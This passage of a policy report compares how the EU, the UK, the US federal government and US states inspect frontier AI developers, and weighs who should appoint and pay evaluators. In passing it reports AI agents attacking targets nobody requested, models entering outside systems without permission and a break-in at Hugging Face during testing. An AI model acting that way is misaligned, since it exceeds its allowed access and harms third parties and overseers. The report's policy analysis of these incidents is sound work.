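The same people expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took two years to reach a fine. At that pace, a case opened now would end in late 2028, when the models in question will be obsolete. In an emergency, the new rules let the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens a case.

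The European Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it needs staff to use them. The AI Office had more than 140 staff by the spring of 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. By comparison, the technical committee at Microsoft had 40 people for one company.

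Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. It has also hired researchers from Google and the UK's testing institute, so the problem seems to be the number of staff more than their quality.

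### Industry's part in the Code

The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up the Code, and gives civil society groups and academics only a supporting role. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the experts leading the work had held dedicated workshops with developers, while other participants mostly typed questions into an online tool and voted on them. They argued that the developers' access had weakened the drafts.

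The Commission answered that 13 independent experts had written the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. That compares well with an earlier EU expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, this group dropped "red lines" for uses such as autonomous weapons in favour of a more positive vision.

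Evidence on whether industry captured the Code is mixed. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have more freedom to decide which threats to fundamental rights deserve the same treatment, which critics had wanted to prevent. But the Code also calls for outside evaluators to test most of the riskiest models, which no developer had to accept before. Meta complained that the Code went well beyond the Act, which suggests that industry did not write the text for itself.

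The AI Office's use of the Code may be the closer parallel to the platform cases. Under its guidelines, the office will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, as Christoph explains. The August requests on copyright fit this approach, since they went to companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues. Rewarding cooperation makes sense for an office with 71 enforcers. It also resembles the many informal meetings that Ireland's privacy regulator held with platforms, and in both cases officials may come to rely on what the friendlier companies choose to tell them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was "very cooperative".

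### Testing by agreement

Britain has no law that lets officials demand access to a frontier model, yet its AI Security Institute has examined more of these models than the EU has. In 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its expansion in the 2026 budget. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

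In September 2025 OpenAI reported that voluntary testing by CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. Companies have good reason to welcome such findings, but voluntary testing is less likely to uncover facts they would rather keep to themselves.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, shows how much depends on the company's choice:

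- In April 2026 the UK institute tested the model and published its results. Germany's cybersecurity agency had only conversations with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.
- In May the Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).
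- Around 1 June Anthropic agreed to let in the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. A month later the access had "not yet concretely materialized", because of an American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).
- In September ENISA began testing Mythos 5, but without the newer version 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release.

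The UK institute therefore got access about five months before ENISA without any legal power to demand it, probably because of its staff and its established relationship with the developers. The Commission said in May that the powers it would gain in August would secure access to Mythos if needed, and ENISA got access a month after those powers began. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had already agreed and the export ban explains part of the delay, but a company has less to gain from stalling when it knows officials can compel it.

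### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from models used inside the company. No other law in force gives officials such regular information about unreleased models, although they see only the company's summary.

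Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR's readers could not tell what Anthropic had left out of its summaries, and this rule gives them at least a description.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban probably would not cover an accurate but uninformative statement, such as Anthropic's that the speed-up in its research was "not yet" twofold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in under 18 minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $900 million.

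Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the emergency office, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI arguably did not have to report it to California.

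The law protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. These may prove to be some of the law's more useful provisions, since leaks exposed Uber's tool for evading inspectors. The protections against retaliation do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, though other state laws may help.

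New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, legislators made it similar to SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state can examine a model or send in inspectors. Both laws make a company follow a safety framework it wrote itself. Researchers found the same weakness in the first audits under the Digital Services Act.

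Congress could also override both laws. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers would have pre-empted state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill after safety advocates objected.

### The FTC and the export order

The American government has no general law on AI safety, so it has used older powers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency had then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

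The FTC has stronger tools than California does. It can compel internal documents, and lying to it is a federal crime. Documents and testimony together eventually showed that Apple's account of its App Store fees was false. But the FTC must look for unfair or deceptive practices, so its best case would be against a company that promised customers a safeguard it did not have. It would have little basis for a case against a company that made no promises and took large risks with an unreleased model. The agency would also have to read the documents it receives, which it struggled to do with Google's 9.5 million pages in 2012.

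The Commerce Department went further in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the government ordered both models offline worldwide three days later, citing a claimed "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. It relied on export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations.

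No other public body has acted against a frontier model so quickly, and if the jailbreak was dangerous, speed mattered. But the government does not have to publish its evidence for an export order or the conditions for lifting it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the problem, made promises or persuaded officials that they had been wrong. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, criticise such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. The ban also deprived another regulator of information by delaying ENISA's access to Mythos.

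### The powers compared

The questions in this table come from the platform cases, where regulators went without one or more of these things.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | FTC demands | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it inspect as well as ask? | Yes, including weights and source code; no known use yet | No | Documents and testimony | Yes, within the agreement |
| Does a false answer carry a penalty? | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Yes, under criminal law | No specific penalty |
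| Does it see unreleased models? | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Summaries of risk from internal use | Only if relevant to a suspected violation | When the company agrees |
| Can outsiders check? | Training summaries; little on safety | Published frameworks and reports, with redactions | Rarely, unless the FTC sues | Some published evaluations |
| Can staff report safely? | Confidential tool; doubtful protection outside the EU | California protects safety staff; New York relies on general labour law | No channel for AI staff | No |
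| Does it have the people? | 71 in two enforcement units | California uses its emergency office; New York is creating an office | Few AI specialists, and a whole economy to police | Over 100 technical staff in the UK, far fewer in the US |

The EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and promises to keep reports confidential. EU law forbids retaliation against people who report breaches. But most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States, where an engineer fired for reporting would probably have to rely on American law.

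Several of these powers are new, and the table describes what the law allows, which may differ from what officials achieve. The EU's powers would be much weaker if courts read the research exemption broadly. The institutes would have less access if a company withdrew its cooperation, as Meta did when it closed CrowdTangle.

### A register of frontier models

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments should begin by registering the most advanced AI models, which is simpler than setting safety rules. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) returns to a proposal she made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Anyone who wanted to deploy such a model in a country would first have to register it with the national government, much as manufacturers register pesticides and companies register securities.

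Hadfield's argument starts from the information gap. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it with publicly known science, and patents disclose how many other technologies work. Regulators cannot study frontier models in these ways, because the models are too expensive to reproduce and companies protect their methods as trade secrets. Governments therefore know largely what developers choose to tell them, and cannot judge which of the competing claims about danger to believe. She calls this a problem of "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for what a state must be able to see in order to govern.

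Registration would require the developer to disclose the computing power and data used in training, the sources of the data, the number of parameters, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the disclosures confidential and could punish false or incomplete entries. Hadfield would set the threshold just above the largest models already in use, because she wants it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, whether or not larger models are dangerous.

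Business customers would also have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Developers would then comply to keep their customers, and foreign companies would need to register to reach the market. Suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using the model. In June the Commerce Department achieved the same effect with a law meant for exports. A registration law could state the grounds for suspension in advance and let the company challenge a suspension, although a government in a hurry could still misuse the law.

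The EU already has part of such a system, since developers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models and supply much of the same information. The EU lacks the duty on customers, which would let the Commission enforce a suspension without pursuing every user individually. The United States had a smaller version under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large training runs and the results of certain safety tests.

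A register would still consist of self-reports. Penalties would discourage lies, but developers often do not know what their models can do, so even honest entries could be incomplete. By comparing entries from every developer, officials might notice that one had found a dangerous ability the others had never tested for. Hadfield claims this as an advantage of the scheme. A register of every developer's secrets would also be an obvious target for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the developers' own.

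The larger difficulty is that Hadfield's duty begins when a developer wants to deploy a model, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems last summer were still in testing. A register could cover such models if developers had to sign up when training began, as the 2023 order required until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

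## Who should inspect AI developers, and who should pay the inspectors?

Hadfield's register would consist of what developers report about themselves. In 2026 the heads of two frontier developers proposed that outsiders inspect developers, with the industry paying most of the cost. Critics replied that inspectors the industry pays and helps choose will end up serving its interests.

### Hassabis's standards body

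*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of its money would come from industry, because the body would need world-class engineers and enough computing power for large tests.

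The scheme would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model that reaches the threshold is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not the developer publishes its weights. All other models are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body and federal agencies test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. They also look for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards.
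4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would keep raising the threshold as models improved, because a fixed one would eventually bring almost every developer, including start-ups, under the rules. Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to write its own later and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

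Thirty days is not long, given that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying only how much AI was speeding up research there. A review before release, like Hadfield's register, would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

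### Amodei's evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a stronger government role, with a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) added a call to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

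His plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

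Dario Amodei has given one reason why embedded evaluators are needed. Although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, he said, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators can also see a model while the company is still training it, which reviewers brought in just before release cannot do. But they have no power to stop anything.

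The slowdown is harder to arrange because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs therefore want neutral guidance backed by the government. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

### The leaked bill and a new agency

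In October Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

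The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This is much narrower than letting an agency block releases from its first day. Amodei wants to slow down now because of what models may do in six to 12 months, and a judge could hardly call such a risk imminent.

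Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints his comparison. The FRONTIER Act would give officials much more power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. Bullock preferred Anthropic's provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have firmer rights to information. He also saw a respectable reason to keep shutdown powers weaker, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse strong ones. Anthropic had already lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models to the export order in June.

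Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Anthropic's draft bill left out some of Amodei's newer ideas because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's promise to revise the passage that overrides state laws, so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

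Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create one new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. They argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because the SEC approves what it does. AI has no comparable laws or agency.

A public inspector can be weak too. OpenAI's plan from June would make CAISI, the government's small AI testing centre, evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would therefore benefit if staff shortages delayed the evaluation. But the institute also thought that government staff might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs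 to assess.

If public money pays for inspections, a firm can lobby against its regulator's budget, as Laffont and Tirole's model suggests. A compulsory levy on the industry would remove that opportunity if Congress did not have to renew it each year.

### Supervisors whom the industry pays

FINRA's members pay for it but cannot choose a different regulator, because nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public has to join. Its record is disputed. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, found "little evidence" that it had policed brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. The group expects a similar body for AI to do worse without an agency like the SEC. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system but cannot replace it. Better Markets and Steele both advocate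 strong regulation, and their views do not show whether a tax-funded agency would have done better with the same brokers.

American banking shows more clearly the risk of letting firms choose their supervisor. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid their federal supervisor a levy, much as firms pay FINRA, but a bank that disliked its supervisor could move to another, and take its fees with it, by changing the type of licence it held. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office drew 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office.

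Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent for his evaluators, but their record is also mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. The people he interviewed described a culture too deferential to the banks, including among staff stationed inside them. Those examiners were public employees with legal powers, and the banks did not choose them. Working beside a company's staff every day seems to risk making inspectors deferential, no matter who pays them.

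The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Under the new one they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also far easier to define than the danger of an AI model.

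### The charge that safety rules are capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's answer that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies.

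The critics' simplest argument is that fixed costs hurt small companies most, as they did after the GDPR. An outside audit costing $10 million a year would take a fifth of a start-up's annual revenue of $50 million.

The standard response is to exempt smaller companies. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the same audit would cost a covered company at most 2 percent of its revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them. One plausible reason is that large customers may demand the same paperwork from small suppliers.

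Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because a revenue threshold does not help a rival whose model is good enough to count as frontier. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical flaws after release. A company can do that for a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Strict tests would therefore probably hit open-weight models hardest, and these are among the cheapest competitors to Google's and Anthropic's products. That burden might still be justified, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. To be fair, the inspecting body would have to set the same limit on danger for open and closed models and publish its reasons when a model failed.

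The critics can also point to Amodei's other proposals. He supports tighter controls on sales of AI chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). These measures could hinder Chinese companies, which build the best open-weight models. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An industry asking the state to help its members slow down together fits George Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

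A slowdown that covered only the leading developers would shrink their lead. If they were 12 months ahead of everyone else and halved their pace for a year, competitors who kept up their speed would cut that lead to six months. The suspicion of capture is much stronger if the limits also bind the followers, or if other rules hold them back while the leaders slow down.

The industry is also divided, as Zuckerberg's opposition shows. A company may oppose a scheme that would help the whole industry if it expects its rivals to gain more, so his objection is only modest evidence that the leaders would not benefit.

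### METR's independence

The remaining complaint is that evaluators and developers belong to the same small circle. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the foundation at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

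METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments and is funded by donations, although it accepts free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that a friendly assessor might have avoided, including that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. Refusing payment protects METR from one kind of pressure, but it makes METR depend on donors, and donations may not be enough to inspect every developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

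It is harder to check whether inspectors share a developer's outlook than whether they take its money. METR and Anthropic both worry most about catastrophe and loss of control. Evaluators who share those concerns are well placed to find such dangers but less likely to ask whether a safety rule shuts out competitors. Adding inspectors with different interests, such as competition officials, would address this better than removing METR.

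### Who appoints, pays, sets the test and publishes

| Scheme | Who appoints the inspector | Who pays | Who sets the test | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with independent members, under federal oversight | Mostly industry | The body, at first with developers' advice | Left open |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR | METR, subject to redactions |
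| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, from a federal register | The developer | Largely the evaluator | The evaluator must report imminent danger to officials |
| White House accord | The company | Left open | No common test | Nobody has to |
| New federal agency | The government | Presumably taxpayers | The agency, under law | The agency, within secrecy rules |

The critics are right that companies choose their inspectors in most of these schemes. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer both chooses and pays the inspector, which is the arrangement that worked worst in Gujarat. Banning fees that depend on the result would not help much, because a company can hire a different inspector next time. Hassabis's proposed body has a better way of appointing inspectors, but developers' influence over its first tests and thresholds could determine which of their competitors it covers.

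Sacks's side has not offered an inspector that meets these conditions either. Without one, each developer chooses, funds and runs its own tests and publishes the results. Real incidents prompted the proposals. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These incidents justify inspecting developers, though they do not prove Amodei's forecast about the internet.

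Whether a scheme moves policy away from the public interest depends on what it replaces. Embedded evaluators add scrutiny where no federal law requires any. A federal law that overrode stronger state rules could leave the public with less scrutiny. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier House draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

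A levy on all frontier developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would answer most of the objections on both sides. Small companies would not have to pay, funding would not depend on the annual budget, and no developer could fire an evaluator for criticizing it. The public body could still come under political pressure, so evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings.

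### What exists in December 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). It commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

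Anthropic went further in October. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR did so in its November assessment, but readers still could not see the evidence Anthropic had removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

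Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

OpenAI also endorsed embedded evaluators, but had a more difficult start. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Embedded evaluators learn little if employees think they could be fired for talking to them,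 which is why METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. By early December, Congress had passed no such law, and Hassabis's standards body was still a proposal.

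State governments have moved faster on auditing. Illinois has a law under which frontier developers will have to bring in outside auditors. California is about to start approving the organisations that check AI risks, and will supervise their work.
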